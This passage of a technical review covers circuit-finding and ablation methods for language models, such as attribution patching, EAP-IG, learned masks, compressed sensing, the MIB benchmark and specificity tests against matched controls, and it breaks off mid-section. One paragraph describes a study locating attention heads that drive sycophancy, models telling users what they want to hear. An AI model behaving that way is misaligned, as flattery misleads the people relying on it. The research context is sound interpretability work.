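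Bair and colleagues compared single ablations with a greedy search on Llama 3.1 8B, choosing five heads for each capability. On a benchmark of maths word problems, removing the five heads chosen by single ablations lowered accuracy by 47.9 points, and finding them took 1,024 evaluations. Removing the five chosen by the greedy search lowered it by 55.4 points, but finding them took 5,120. The gap was wider for swearing, with a reduction of 59.9 points for single ablations and 87.5 for the greedy search. So the scores did change after the first heads were removed, at least for swearing. A greedy search can still miss a pair of heads that compensate for each other, because ablating either one alone has no effect in the first round.

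### Gradient approximations

Attribution patching estimates all the single ablations at once. Take an edge from part u to part v. Let z be u's output on the original text and z′ its output on an altered text, such as one with a different name. The estimated change in the loss L from swapping z for z′ on that edge is

(z′ − z) · (gradient of L with respect to v's input)

The loss can be any measure, with its sign chosen so that higher is worse. Each pair of texts needs two forward passes, one per text, to compute every z and z′, and one backward pass to compute every gradient. The number of passes doesn't depend on how many edges the model has. Syed and colleagues applied this method to edges and named it edge attribution patching (EAP).

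EAP approximates real patching poorly. On a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that EAP scores explained only 27% of the variance in the effects of real patching (R² = 0.27) and overestimated those effects about twofold. Even so, on two of three tasks, EAP was better than an established search based on real patching at recovering circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand. Ranking edges requires less accuracy than measuring their effects. The hand-found circuits are also an imperfect standard for comparison, as Syed and colleagues point out.

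A gradient taken only at the original text can also be misleading when the model is already very sure of its answer. A small change to an important edge then does almost nothing to the output, so the edge scores near zero. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, address this with integrated gradients, an older technique for attributing predictions to input words. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the token vectors of the two texts in steps, runs the model on each blend and averages the gradients:

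(z′ − z) · (1/m) Σ (gradient of L with respect to v's input, on the blend that is k/m original), for k = 1 to m

They use m = 5, so the method takes about five times as much compute as EAP. It also makes KL divergence usable again. The last of the five blends is the original text, where KL divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, but the gradient is not zero at the other four.

Hanna and colleagues judged the methods by faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that a circuit preserves when every edge outside it takes its value from the altered text:

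F = (circuit's score − fully altered model's score) / (intact model's score − fully altered model's score)

On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, EAP's circuits had almost no faithfulness until they contained 1,000 edges, partly because EAP gave too low a score to the edge from the token vectors to the first MLP block. EAP-IG avoided this. Its circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six tasks, and when the task was to name a capital city's country, their faithfulness was higher by at least 0.2 at every circuit size. But on indirect object identification, circuits found by real patching soon passed 0.8 faithfulness, while those from both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6 when the loss was the logit difference.

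EAP-IG agreed better with real patching than EAP did only on roughly the top 50 edges, which are the ones that matter for a small circuit. Over all the edges, its ranking was further from the ranking by real patching than EAP's was. Hanna and colleagues also warn against judging a circuit by its overlap with another. Their circuits for capitals and for word categories ("diamonds" are "gems") had a node overlap of 0.58, but the category circuit preserved 61% of performance on the capitals task, while the capitals circuit preserved only 20% on the category task.

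Relevance patching changes the backward pass instead of adding steps. It treats certain quantities inside the nonlinear operations as constants, so the estimate depends less on the slope at one point. *RelP* (2025) compares relevance patching with ordinary attribution patching on 100 prompts in each of eight models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2 7B, and finds that the scores from relevance patching follow those from real patching more closely, especially for MLP outputs and the residual stream. Arora and colleagues note that it can directly replace integrated gradients for nodes or edges.

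These estimates all depend on the altered text. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does without it. The method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights and averages it over several paraphrases of each prompt. A singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a set of vectors, then separates what the prompts have in common from what varies. A head scores highly if its layer's gradients agree across prompts and it accounts for much of the shared part. On twelve tasks in two small models, the rankings were about as good as those of the EAP family or better. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the ten highest-ranked heads all belonged to the known circuit. The method still needs good paraphrases, and a large gradient shared by many prompts is only indirect evidence that removing the head would matter.

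### Learned masks

A mask gives every edge a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of its own signal the edge keeps. Training adjusts all these numbers together, typically to minimise

KL(intact model ‖ masked model) + λ × (sum of the mask values)

The KL term keeps the predictions close to the original model's. The other term, weighted by λ, pushes the edges' mask values towards zero, so a larger λ gives a smaller circuit. After training, the edges with mask values above a cut-off are kept. KL divergence works here because the masked model already differs from the intact one, so the gradient of the divergence is generally not zero.

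The mask weakens many edges in the same run, so training can account for interactions between them, which single ablations and gradient estimates ignore. However, training the mask takes more memory and time. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, could run one such method, uniform gradient sampling, only on their two smallest language models. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Ensemble Strategies for Circuit Localization Methods*, cut the training time by starting the mask from EAP-IG scores.

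### Random subsets and regression

Another way to capture the effect of removing several parts is to remove many random groups and infer each part's effect from the results. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) call their version component attribution in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*. They fix an output measure (for classifiers, the logit of the right class minus the highest logit among the wrong classes) and ablate a random 5% or 10% of the model's components. They repeat this thousands of times with new subsets, then fit a linear regression that predicts the output measure from the list of ablated components. Each component's coefficient is its score, and the predicted effect of ablating a set is the sum of its members' scores.

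Shah and colleagues tested the scores on random subsets of components that they had not used to fit the regression. For an image classifier with 22,720 components, the predicted and actual outputs had an average correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.34 for scores from single ablations and 0.17 for gradient estimates. The regression used 100,000 ablated runs and the single ablations used 22,720, but the regression still predicted better with between a half and a fifth as many runs. Most of their experiments concern images, though the method also predicted the effects of ablations in GPT-2 and in Phi-2, another small language model.

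The regression does better partly because it measures each part while others are missing. In the earlier example, two heads can each do the copying alone, and removing both causes a loss of E. If a researcher ablates each head independently in a tenth of the runs, then a tenth of the runs that lack one head also lack the other, so each head gets a score of about 0.1E. Single ablation would score both at zero. The regression detects both heads, but it badly underestimates the effect of removing both, since their scores add up to only 0.2E.

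Bair and colleagues reduce the number of runs by assuming that only a few heads matter. Their method comes from compressed sensing, which recovers a signal with few nonzero entries from a small number of measurements. In theory, the number of measurements needed to find k important heads among N grows like k log(N/k), far more slowly than N.

1. Draw 100 to 200 random sets of heads, balanced so that every head appears in about the same number of sets.
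2. Zero each set in turn and record the model's accuracy y on about 100 problems.
3. Fit y ≈ β + Σ xⱼ, summed over the heads j in the ablated set, with a penalty on the total size of the coefficients x. This form of regression, the Lasso, sets most coefficients to zero.
4. Select the five heads with the most negative coefficients and ablate them together on the full benchmark.

On the maths word problems, the method used 100 evaluations of Llama 3.1 8B to find five heads whose removal lowered accuracy by 48.4 points. Ablating heads one at a time achieved about the same drop with 1,024 evaluations. For swearing, the method achieved a drop of 85.4 points with 200 evaluations, nearly equalling the greedy search. It did worse on rhyming, lowering accuracy by 34.5 points compared with 59.3 for the greedy search. Across six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, removing five heads lowered scores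 by 23 to 61 points on the maths problems and by about one point or less on general benchmarks.

The choice of five heads is less certain than these figures suggest. With 100 evaluations, the method found on average only a third of the five heads that single ablation ranked highest, and with 300 it found just over half. Bair and colleagues explain that two heads account for a drop of 35 points, so which heads fill the other three places hardly matters. A study of arithmetic by other researchers had already picked out the same two heads, which is good independent support for the pair. One tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. The selected heads are not a full circuit, since the model performed badly when Bair and colleagues kept them and removed most of the others.

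Their linear model treats interactions between heads as noise. A rival method, ProxySPEX, estimates the interactions but needs more runs. With 500 runs it matched what compressed sensing achieved with 300, although it searched only 96 heads instead of 1,024. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ProxySPEX, whose developers had used 5,000 runs on similar problems. Ignoring interactions does little harm when a behaviour depends on two strong heads. Assuming that few heads matter is much less safe when a behaviour is spread over many, where the Lasso tends to keep some heads and drop others that do similar work.

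### Effect against the number of parts

Plotting the effect against the number of ablated parts shows whether the behaviour collapses after the first few or declines steadily. A single figure, such as a 48-point drop from ablating five heads, doesn't show what ablating four or ten would have done. In Llama 3.1 8B, the curve for maths flattens after about five heads. Zhang and colleagues likewise judge a ranking of units by how quickly performance changes as they corrupt more of the top-ranked ones.

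Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues plot the KL divergence against the fraction of heads ablated, once in ranked order and five times in random order. The ranking starts with the heads whose activity carries the most information jointly with other heads. In all four models they tested, ablating in ranked order changed the output more than ablating at random. The random comparison is needed because removing enough heads will damage any model, so a high divergence at 30% of heads is, by itself, only weak evidence that those heads are especially important.

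A circuit's size also depends on where one reads the curve. Elimadi trained two versions of GPT-2 small further, one normally and one on inputs altered to raise its loss (adversarial training), then used EAP-IG to find circuits for indirect object identification. Both versions answered more than 99% of prompts correctly.

| Faithfulness required | Edges needed, normal training | Edges needed, adversarial training |
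|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

At 70% the normal model appears to have the smaller circuit, but at 95% its circuit is eight times larger than the other model's. The normal model's curve rises quickly to about 87% and then very slowly, which suggests that a small core of components contributes most of the effect and many others each add a little. The area under the curve favours the normal model, so it doesn't show that the order reverses between 70% and 95%.

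Faithfulness does not always rise steadily as edges are added, either. On the task of completing a span of years, the normal model's circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.94 with 2,000 edges, fell to 0.87 with 4,000 and recovered to 0.97 with 8,000. On indirect object identification, circuits of up to 64 edges had negative faithfulness, meaning that they gave the wrong name a larger advantage over the right one than the fully altered model did. Elimadi suspects that the cause is the ranking, which sorted edges by the absolute value of their scores and so included edges that work against the right answer.

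### Results on the MIB benchmark

Mueller and colleagues built MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, to compare selection methods on equal terms. It covers indirect object identification, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours and school science questions, in four models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Each method supplies circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. MIB computes the faithfulness F of each from the logit difference and reduces the curve to two numbers:

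CPR = area under F, and CMD = area between F and 1

where circuit size runs from 0 to 1. CPR rewards circuits that perform the task well, and higher is better. CMD rewards circuits that behave like the whole model, including parts that work against the right answer, and zero is perfect. The table gives CMD for three of the benchmark's settings. The last column comes from a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit. It is the chance that a method scores a random edge from the circuit above a random edge from outside it.

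| Method | Names, GPT-2 small (CMD) | Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B (CMD) | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B (CMD) | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Real patching, one edge at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.81 |
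| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients on whole nodes | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average across all settings, on both CMD and CPR. Blending the activations inside the model was often as good or better on CMD, but it takes longer because the number of runs also grows with the number of layers. Selecting whole nodes did badly, partly because including a node counts as including every edge that leaves it.

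Real patching, which the gradient methods approximate, was excellent on GPT-2 small but surprisingly poor elsewhere. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for it because it is so slow, which may explain part of the difference. They also suggest that exact scores for single edges imperfectly predict what happens when many edges change together. However, the learned mask considers edges together and still did not score best, so interactions between edges cannot be the full explanation.

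Circuits found with values from matched texts also beat those found with mean or optimal ablation, but this is weak evidence against the other two replacements because MIB also uses matched texts for its evaluation. CMD is also insensitive to how well small circuits perform. Circuits with up to 1% of the edges occupy only 1% of the horizontal axis, so a method whose circuits preserved nothing below that size would score only about 0.01 worse.

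Three teams entered eight new methods in a 2025 competition. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mondorf and colleagues achieved the best CPR scores by averaging the scores of three gradient methods and a learned mask. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, they reached 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG with blended inputs. Like the hand-made circuit's scores above 100%, a CPR this far above 1 is a sign that the circuit is strong, not that it is faithful.

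In *Improving Circuit Faithfulness via Better Edge Selection*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) kept the EAP-IG scores and improved how the circuit is built from them. They recomputed the scores on resampled data and dropped edges whose sign was unstable, reserved a share of the circuit for edges with positive scores, and replaced greedy assembly with an exact optimisation. They highlight their CMD scores as especially strong, but the best earlier methods already scored so close to zero that most of the gains were about 0.01. On multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B, the new method scored 0.45, far worse than plain EAP at 0.09.

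Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is clearly best, because the best method depends on the metric. They did not compare running times. Methods that score reasonably well can also select rather different edges. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the top 200 edges from two attribution methods overlapped by 42% on average. It is therefore sensible to use the methods that need little compute to find candidates, then ablate those candidates as a group in the original model.

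## Testing whether the effect is specific to the behaviour

Ablating the candidates as a group shows whether the behaviour depends on them, but everything else the model does may depend on them too. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, removing one head damaged coding as well as maths.

The heads with the largest effects are not always the most specific. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studies sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. In its single-head ablations, two heads in layer 22 changed the output most, but a head in layer 30 stood out on a ratio comparing its effect on sycophancy with its effect on a baseline. Two other heads, which the researchers had expected to be selective for particular kinds of sycophancy, had no causal effect.

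### Three measures of specificity

Specificity is how much more an ablation harms the target behaviour than it harms others. Write h(A → B) for the harm to task B from ablating the units selected for task A. The harm can be a fall in accuracy, a fall in the right answer's log-probability, or a KL divergence. With A as the target and C as a control task, three measures are in use:

difference = h(A → A) − h(A → C)

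ratio = h(A → A) / h(A → C)

cross-task gap = h(A → A) − average of h(B → A) over the other tasks B

The difference and the ratio compare one ablation's effects on two tasks, whereas the cross-task gap compares the effects of several ablations on one task. This matters when some tasks are more fragile than others. Suppose that ablating A's units lowers accuracy by 60 points on A and by 20 on B. The difference is 40 points, so the units look specific to A. But if ablating B's units lowers accuracy on A by 55 points, the cross-task gap is only 5 points, because task A is easy to break.

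The gap depends on which other tasks the researcher includes. If several of them rely on the same mechanism as A, the gap will be small even if the units do what the researcher supposes. The sets being compared may also differ in size, since one task's circuit can contain many times more units than another's.

A matched control avoids the problem of size because it is a randomly drawn set of units with the same size and mix of types or layers as the selected set. On its own, it shows only that the selected units matter more to the target task than other units do. A researcher can combine both comparisons by computing the difference for the selected set and for each matched control. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) makes this kind of double comparison on five tasks that each combine simpler skills. The candidate units were more selective than their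 matched controls on some tasks but not others.

### How a small denominator inflates the ratio

The ratio of target harm to control harm is unstable when the control harm is close to zero, although a result like "19 times as much harm" is easy to grasp. The ablation in the Aunt Sally example had a KL divergence of 0.19 nats on the target text. If the divergence on control text were 0.001 nats instead of 0.01, the ratio would be 190 instead of 19, even though the control text is practically unaffected in both cases. The difference between the target and control divergences would change only from 0.180 to 0.189 nats.

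Elimadi compared feature attributions on indirect object identification with attributions on ordinary web text. The task scores were around 10⁻² and the web-text scores around 10⁻⁸, a ratio of about a million. Elimadi called the ratio uninformative because the web-text scores were negligible in both models being compared.

The same thing happens when the denominator comes from random heads. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) selected heads by their attention patterns in three models that use about a billion parameters per token, and replaced the heads' outputs with mean values. In OLMo 1B, ablating five heads that attend to the repeated name lowered accuracy on indirect object identification by 32 percentage points. Ablating one random set of five heads from the same layers raised accuracy by 5 points, so Xu described the ratio as infinite. Over ten random sets,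 accuracy fell by 6.6 points on average, and the ratio was 4.8. The estimated difference changed much less, from 37 points to about 25.

Xu's largest finite ratio, 34, comes from a different model, OLMoE. Ablating five selected heads lowered accuracy by 18 points, while ablating ten random sets lowered it by 0.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5.1. An average over ten sets is uncertain by about 1.6 points, so the true average could easily be 2, which would reduce the ratio to 9. Reporting both effects and the spread is safer than reporting the ratio. The selected heads' effect is about 3.4 standard deviations from the random average, which is good evidence that they matter more than randomly chosen heads.

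### Testing specificity on held-out data

A sound test of specificity has five steps.

1. Choose a control task that doesn't call for the target behaviour, and check that the intact model can do both tasks.
2. Split the target examples into two halves, and select the units using only the first half.
3. Ablate the selected units on the second half and on the control task, and compute the difference in harm.
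4. Draw many matched controls that exclude the selected units, and compute the same difference for each.
5. Count how many of the B controls have a difference at least as large as the selected set's. If the count is k, the Monte Carlo p-value is (k + 1) / (B + 1).

The examples used to choose the heads must be separate from those used to test them, because choosing the highest scores favours heads that scored well by chance. Suppose none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads affected the behaviour, and their measured effects were pure noise. The five highest would still average about 2.2 standard errors above zero on the examples used to choose them, but about zero on new examples.

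Matching by layer is needed because heads in some layers do more general damage than heads in others when removed. It works less well in the first layer, where removing almost any head can be destructive. Xu tested heads on sequences such as days of the week, where the model must give the next item. In OLMo 1B, the five selected heads were all in the first layer, and ablating them lowered accuracy by 80.5 points. But ablating five random heads from that layer lowered it by 57.5 points on average. The selected heads may still matter more than the others, but the comparison reveals little about their role because both ablations badly damage the model.

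The p-value estimates how often a randomly drawn set would look at least as specific as the selected one. Adding one to the numerator and denominator counts the selected set among the draws, so the p-value can never be zero. Its smallest possible value is about 0.001 with 1,000 controls, 0.005 with 200 and 0.09 with ten. Ten draws, as in Xu's experiments, are enough to reveal an unusual control but too few to reach the usual 0.05 threshold.

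A control task is particularly hard to find for induction. Ordinary prose repeats names and phrases, so induction helps in many places in a sample of web text. Ablating a true induction head should therefore make the model's predictions on that text somewhat worse, and a researcher who treats all of that harm as non-specific will underestimate how specific the head is to induction.

### Huang's audit of GPT-2 small

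Juli Huang ran a similar test in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*. The target task was a simple form of induction. GPT-2 small read four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and had to predict the fourth. Huang wrote 200 such examples and split the set into two halves. The control task was 200 sums of two numbers from 1 to 20, in the form "Q: 7+12=".

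Huang zeroed each of the 144 heads in turn and recorded how much the log-probability of the right answer fell. Huang also tried the mistaken version of the ablation, which zeroes values after the output projection. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the five highest-scoring heads were entirely different.

The correct ablation selected three heads in the first layer, one in the second and one in the last. On the held-out half, ablating one of these heads reduced performance by 0.412 nats on average. The average reduction was 0.029 nats for random sets of five heads and 0.051 nats for layer-matched sets. None of the 1,000 random sets reached 0.412 nats, and the p-value was 0.001 for both controls.

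That result is to be expected, because Huang had chosen the five heads with the largest effects and the ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same on both halves (a rank correlation of 0.974). Hardly any other set could have matched those five. The comparison confirms that the effects are stable across examples, but the control task is needed to test whether they are specific to copying.

Ablating the five heads harmed copying by 0.412 nats, which was 0.139 nats more than it harmed arithmetic. The harm to arithmetic was therefore 0.273 nats, about two thirds of the harm to copying. The table gives the corresponding figures for the random sets and for DistilGPT2, a smaller model on which Huang repeated the test.

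| Heads ablated | Loss on copying (nats) | Loss on arithmetic (nats) | Difference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, five selected | 0.412 | 0.273 | 0.139 |
| GPT-2 small, average random set | 0.029 | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| DistilGPT2, five selected | 0.586 | 0.094 | 0.492 |
| DistilGPT2, average random set | 0.080 | 0.057 | 0.023 |

In GPT-2 small, the p-value for the difference was 0.078, because 77 of the 1,000 random sets favoured copying over arithmetic by at least as much as the selected heads did. Huang had committed in advance to doing one larger run, with 500 examples per task, and reporting it whatever the outcome. In that run, the difference fell to 0.056 nats and the p-value rose to 0.274.

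A shortage of examples is not a good explanation for the failure, because more examples would make the estimate for each head more precise without removing the real differences between heads that make random sets vary. The heads also failed to stand out even though the selection favoured a positive result. Huang chose them for how much ablating them harmed copying, and that harm is the first term of the difference.

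Huang concludes that the five heads have a repeatable effect larger than that of matched controls, but that the effect is not reliably specific to copying. Huang does not claim that the heads compute induction, and the three in the first layer come too early to be induction heads. They could supply information that induction and many other predictions use.

Two features of the design further limit the result. Huang used only zero ablation, so some of the damage to both tasks may come from zero being an unnatural value for a head's output. The figure of 0.412 nats is also an average over five separate ablations, and Huang computed the controls from the same single-head effects. This saved a great deal of computing but left out any effect of ablating several heads at once.

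### Whether arithmetic was a fair control

GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right but none of the sums. Accuracy would have been a very misleading measure here, because accuracy on the sums was already 0% and couldn't fall. Any ablation that harmed copying would have appeared to leave arithmetic untouched, so its effect would have looked perfectly specific to copying.

Accuracy near 100% can also hide harm. The intact model's average log-probability for the right word was −0.83, a typical probability of about 44%. A further loss of 0.412 nats would lower this to about 29%, which may still be the highest of any word. Xu found a clear case in OLMo 1B, on sentences that require a year later than a given one. Ablating five heads lowered accuracy only from 99.6% to 99.0%, but it reduced the average logit advantage of valid years over invalid ones by 1.98, from about 5.

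Log-probability avoids the floor because it can always fall further, and Huang was right to use it. But a fall is hard to interpret when the model can't do the task. The average log-probability of the right sum was −7.44, a typical probability of about 0.06%. A model that guessed evenly among the 39 possible sums, from 2 to 40, would score −3.66. GPT-2 small did far worse, so it was presumably giving most of its probability to something other than a plausible answer.

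The loss of 0.273 nats therefore can't be damage to an ability to add. It may be a change in how likely the model is to write a number after an equals sign, or a side effect of general disruption. Arithmetic is still somewhat useful for detecting general disruption, but it isn't a fair test of whether the heads serve other abilities. Subject–verb agreement, which GPT-2 small handles well, would have been a better choice. Huang tried no other control tasks.

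The same objection weakens the positive result from DistilGPT2, which also scored 0% on arithmetic. The five heads there passed the specificity test with a p-value of 0.001, so they clearly matter more for copying than for whatever the model does with sums. It is still unknown whether ablating them also harms tasks that DistilGPT2 can actually do.

### Six tasks in five models

The cross-task gap makes better use of tasks the model can do, because each serves as a control for the others. Michael Li and Nishant Subramani measured it in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* for five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen3 4B. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about objects' colours, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of school science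 questions.

Li and Subramani scored every unit on each of 1,000 examples per task and kept the top 10% for each example. A task's circuit consisted of the units kept for at least half of its examples. They then zeroed each circuit and measured accuracy on 200 held-out examples of every task. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the units and once with single MLP neurons. They scored the units with both EAP-IG and relevance patching.

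They also compared each circuit with a matched control, using a quantity they call necessity:

necessity = (accuracy after ablating the control − accuracy after ablating the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

The table gives averages over the models and tasks, except for reuse, which is a median. Reuse is the share of one example's units that belong to the task's circuit, so it measures how consistently a model uses the same units for a task.

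| Units and scoring method | Necessity | Cross-task gap, zero ablation (points) | Cross-task gap, mean ablation (points) | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 88.6% |
| Heads and MLP blocks, relevance patching | 0.11 | 5.4 | 6.9 | 78.4% |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 | 3.9% |
| Neurons, relevance patching | 0.50 | 26.8 | 30.7 | 4.5% |

Li and Subramani found that ablating the EAP-IG circuits of heads and MLP blocks did far more damage than ablating matched controls. But a task lost about as much accuracy when they ablated another task's circuit as when they ablated its own. A researcher who had studied only addition would have found a stable circuit that the model clearly needed, with no reason to suspect that it was just as important for science questions.

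This happened because the circuits were largely the same. Li and Subramani measured their overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of units that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. For EAP-IG circuits from two different tasks, the average was 0.56. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of these heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. Another attended to the important parts of the prompt, such as the digits in a sum or the names in a sentence.

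The near-zero gap is real, but it is weaker evidence about small sets of heads than it may seem. Gemma 2 2B's addition circuit consisted of about 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks and no heads. In Llama 3.2 3B, the top 10% for addition regularly included all 28 MLP blocks. Removing nearly every MLP block would ruin performance on any task, so these circuits could hardly have been specific. They also leave too few MLP blocks for a control with the same mix of parts, so their high necessity is hard to interpret.

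Relevance patching gave circuits with somewhat better specificity. The gap averaged 5.4 points, but it was about 13 points in each version of Gemma and within about a point of zero in the other three models. These circuits had a necessity of only 0.11, meaning that ablating them did little more damage than ablating random sets.

### Specific neurons that change from example to example

Neuron circuits passed the cross-task test much more convincingly. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the addition circuit's neurons removed all of the model's accuracy on addition. The colour questions and the two ARC tasks lost 55 to 72% of their accuracy when their own circuits were ablated. When another task's circuit was ablated instead, these four tasks lost 26 to 31% on average. Circuits for different tasks shared almost no neurons, except those for the two ARC tasks.

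The neuron circuits varied widely in size, but size can't explain the gap in every case. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuit for the colour questions had about 6,900 neurons, which may account for some of the damage it did. But the circuit for the hard ARC questions had only about 170, and ablating it still harmed that task more than ablating the other tasks' circuits, which averaged around 2,600. Larger circuits were also less specific. When Li and Subramani kept the top 30% of neurons instead of 10%, the average gap fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points with EAP-IG and from 26.8 to 14.8 with relevance patching.

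The neuron circuits describe a task's individual examples badly. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons selected for one example belonged to the task's circuit. This poor fit can cause problems, as in indirect object identification, where ablating the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. That result might suggest that the model spreads the task over too many neurons for the ablation to matter.

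An experiment with sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B, which behaved much like neurons on most measures, points to another explanation. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across examples of indirect object identification left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each example's own top features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. Li and Subramani infer that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ between examples and so were lost when the examples were pooled. This inference rests on which features recur, not on a control for the example-by-example ablation, so it is unclear how much of the drop is specific to the behaviour.

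Task difficulty is a problem here, as it was in Huang's audit. Boolean logic has only two possible answers, and Gemma 2 2B got 51% of the held-out examples right, about the same as guessing. No ablation could lower that by much, so the low necessity of the Boolean circuits isn't evidence that the model lacks units for logic.

### Shared parts and disagreement between methods

If two tasks' circuits share many parts, one remedy is to test only the parts they don't share. Li and Subramani did this for circuits of heads and MLP blocks, counting a part as in a task's circuit only if it was listed for every example. They ablated the parts shared by two tasks, then the parts exclusive to each.

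For addition, the exclusive parts were highly specific. Removing them eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and an average of 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, removing the shared parts did the most damage, and removing the exclusive parts harmed other tasks about as much as their own, or more. Some of the exclusive parts may be noise from the scoring method. Others may contribute to the task only together with the shared parts, in which case removing the shared parts first would hide their contribution.

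The scoring methods also gave different circuits for the same task. The EAP-IG and relevance-patching circuits had an average overlap of only 0.23 for heads and MLP blocks and 0.16 for neurons. For heads and MLP blocks, the EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks overlapped more than this, so changing the scoring method changed a circuit more than changing the task did.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to name the parts responsible for a behaviour. It is less serious for the contrast between coarse and fine units, which appeared with both methods and remained when Li and Subramani used mean ablation instead of zeros. With mean ablation, the accuracy drops for circuits of heads and MLP blocks had a correlation of 0.97 with those from zero ablation, and the neuron circuits became slightly more specific. All five models are small by current standards, and none of the tasks requires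 a long answer, so larger models may separate their tasks more cleanly.

### Copying heads against 200 similar sets

A set of heads that copy the wrong name provides a more favourable case. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied how Pythia, a family of open models with saved checkpoints, learns indirect object identification. For a period early in training, the models rank the repeated name above the right one. At its worst checkpoint, the 160-million-parameter version ranked the right name higher on only 31.7% of prompts, below the 50% expected from guessing.

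Dahiya and Blondin looked for heads that caused this mistake, so a successful ablation here improves the answer. They replaced the output of one head at a time and kept the 21 of 144 heads whose replacement raised both the right name's probability and its lead over two wrong names. After ranking these heads on separate validation prompts, they kept the set fixed.

They separated the data more strictly than a random split would, by dividing the remaining names and sentence templates into two groups with no overlap. They used one group to compute the mean outputs that served as replacement values, and the other only to measure the effect. Huang's two halves contained different examples but shared one template and one pool of words, so heads tuned to that template would have passed on both halves.

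The specificity test compared the 21 heads with 200 control sets made of similar heads. For each selected head, Dahiya and Blondin looked in the same layer for heads that resembled it in six respects:

- how much the head attends from the end of the sentence to the first mention of the repeated name, to its second mention, and to the right name (three separate measures)
- the size of its output at the end of the sentence
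- how directly that output promotes the repeated name
- how strongly its value vector at the first mention depends on which name is there

These controls are a much harder test than random heads, which may not attend to names at all. Replacing the selected heads raised the logit difference between the right name and the repeated name by 1.092, while replacing the 200 control sets changed it by between −0.023 and +0.056. On a stricter measure, in which the right name also has to beat an unrelated third name, replacing the selected heads produced a gain of 0.410, and no control set produced a gain of more than 0.054. Both p-values were 0.005, the lowest possible with 200 controls.

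A separately trained model of the same size gave a much smaller margin. Its 12 selected heads raised the logit difference by 0.319, while the best control set raised it by 0.316. The p-value was again 0.005. On the stricter measure, at least one control set beat the selected heads, and the p-value was 0.015. This is a good reason to report the range of the controls alongside the p-value, which can be the same whether the separation is large or marginal.

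The wide separation in the official model is also partly due to how Dahiya and Blondin chose the heads. They screened all 144 and kept every one that passed, so the control sets contained only heads that had failed the screen. As expected, replacing those heads did little. The controls do rule out one simple explanation, that any heads which attend to names and write strongly at the end of the sentence would have the same effect.

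Dahiya and Blondin compared the selected heads with similar heads on one task, but did not compare the selected heads' effects across tasks. These heads may copy many things besides names, and ablating them may have harmed other abilities. Of the three measures above, Dahiya and Blondin used a strong matched control but did not measure the difference in harm or the cross-task gap.

They did test what information the heads carry, which is arguably better evidence than another set of controls. They replaced only the selected heads' value vectors at the first mention of the repeated name with vectors from a prompt that had a different name there. In the official model, the repeated name's logit fell by 2.025 and the substituted name's rose by 2.257. If the heads merely disrupted the prediction, or always favoured the repeated name, we would not expect the substituted name's logit to rise.

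## Behaviours that a small set of features does account for

An English verb agrees with its subject even when another noun comes between them. After "The athlete that the managers like", the next word should be "does", not "do", although "managers" is nearer. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) traced how a small language model completes such sentences and found that ablating a few features removes its preference for the right verb.

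They used the 70-million-parameter version of Pythia, which has six layers. In each layer, they trained separate sparse autoencoders on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, each with 64 features per activation dimension.

### From a pair of prompts to a score

The data are pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". For the first prompt, the output measure is

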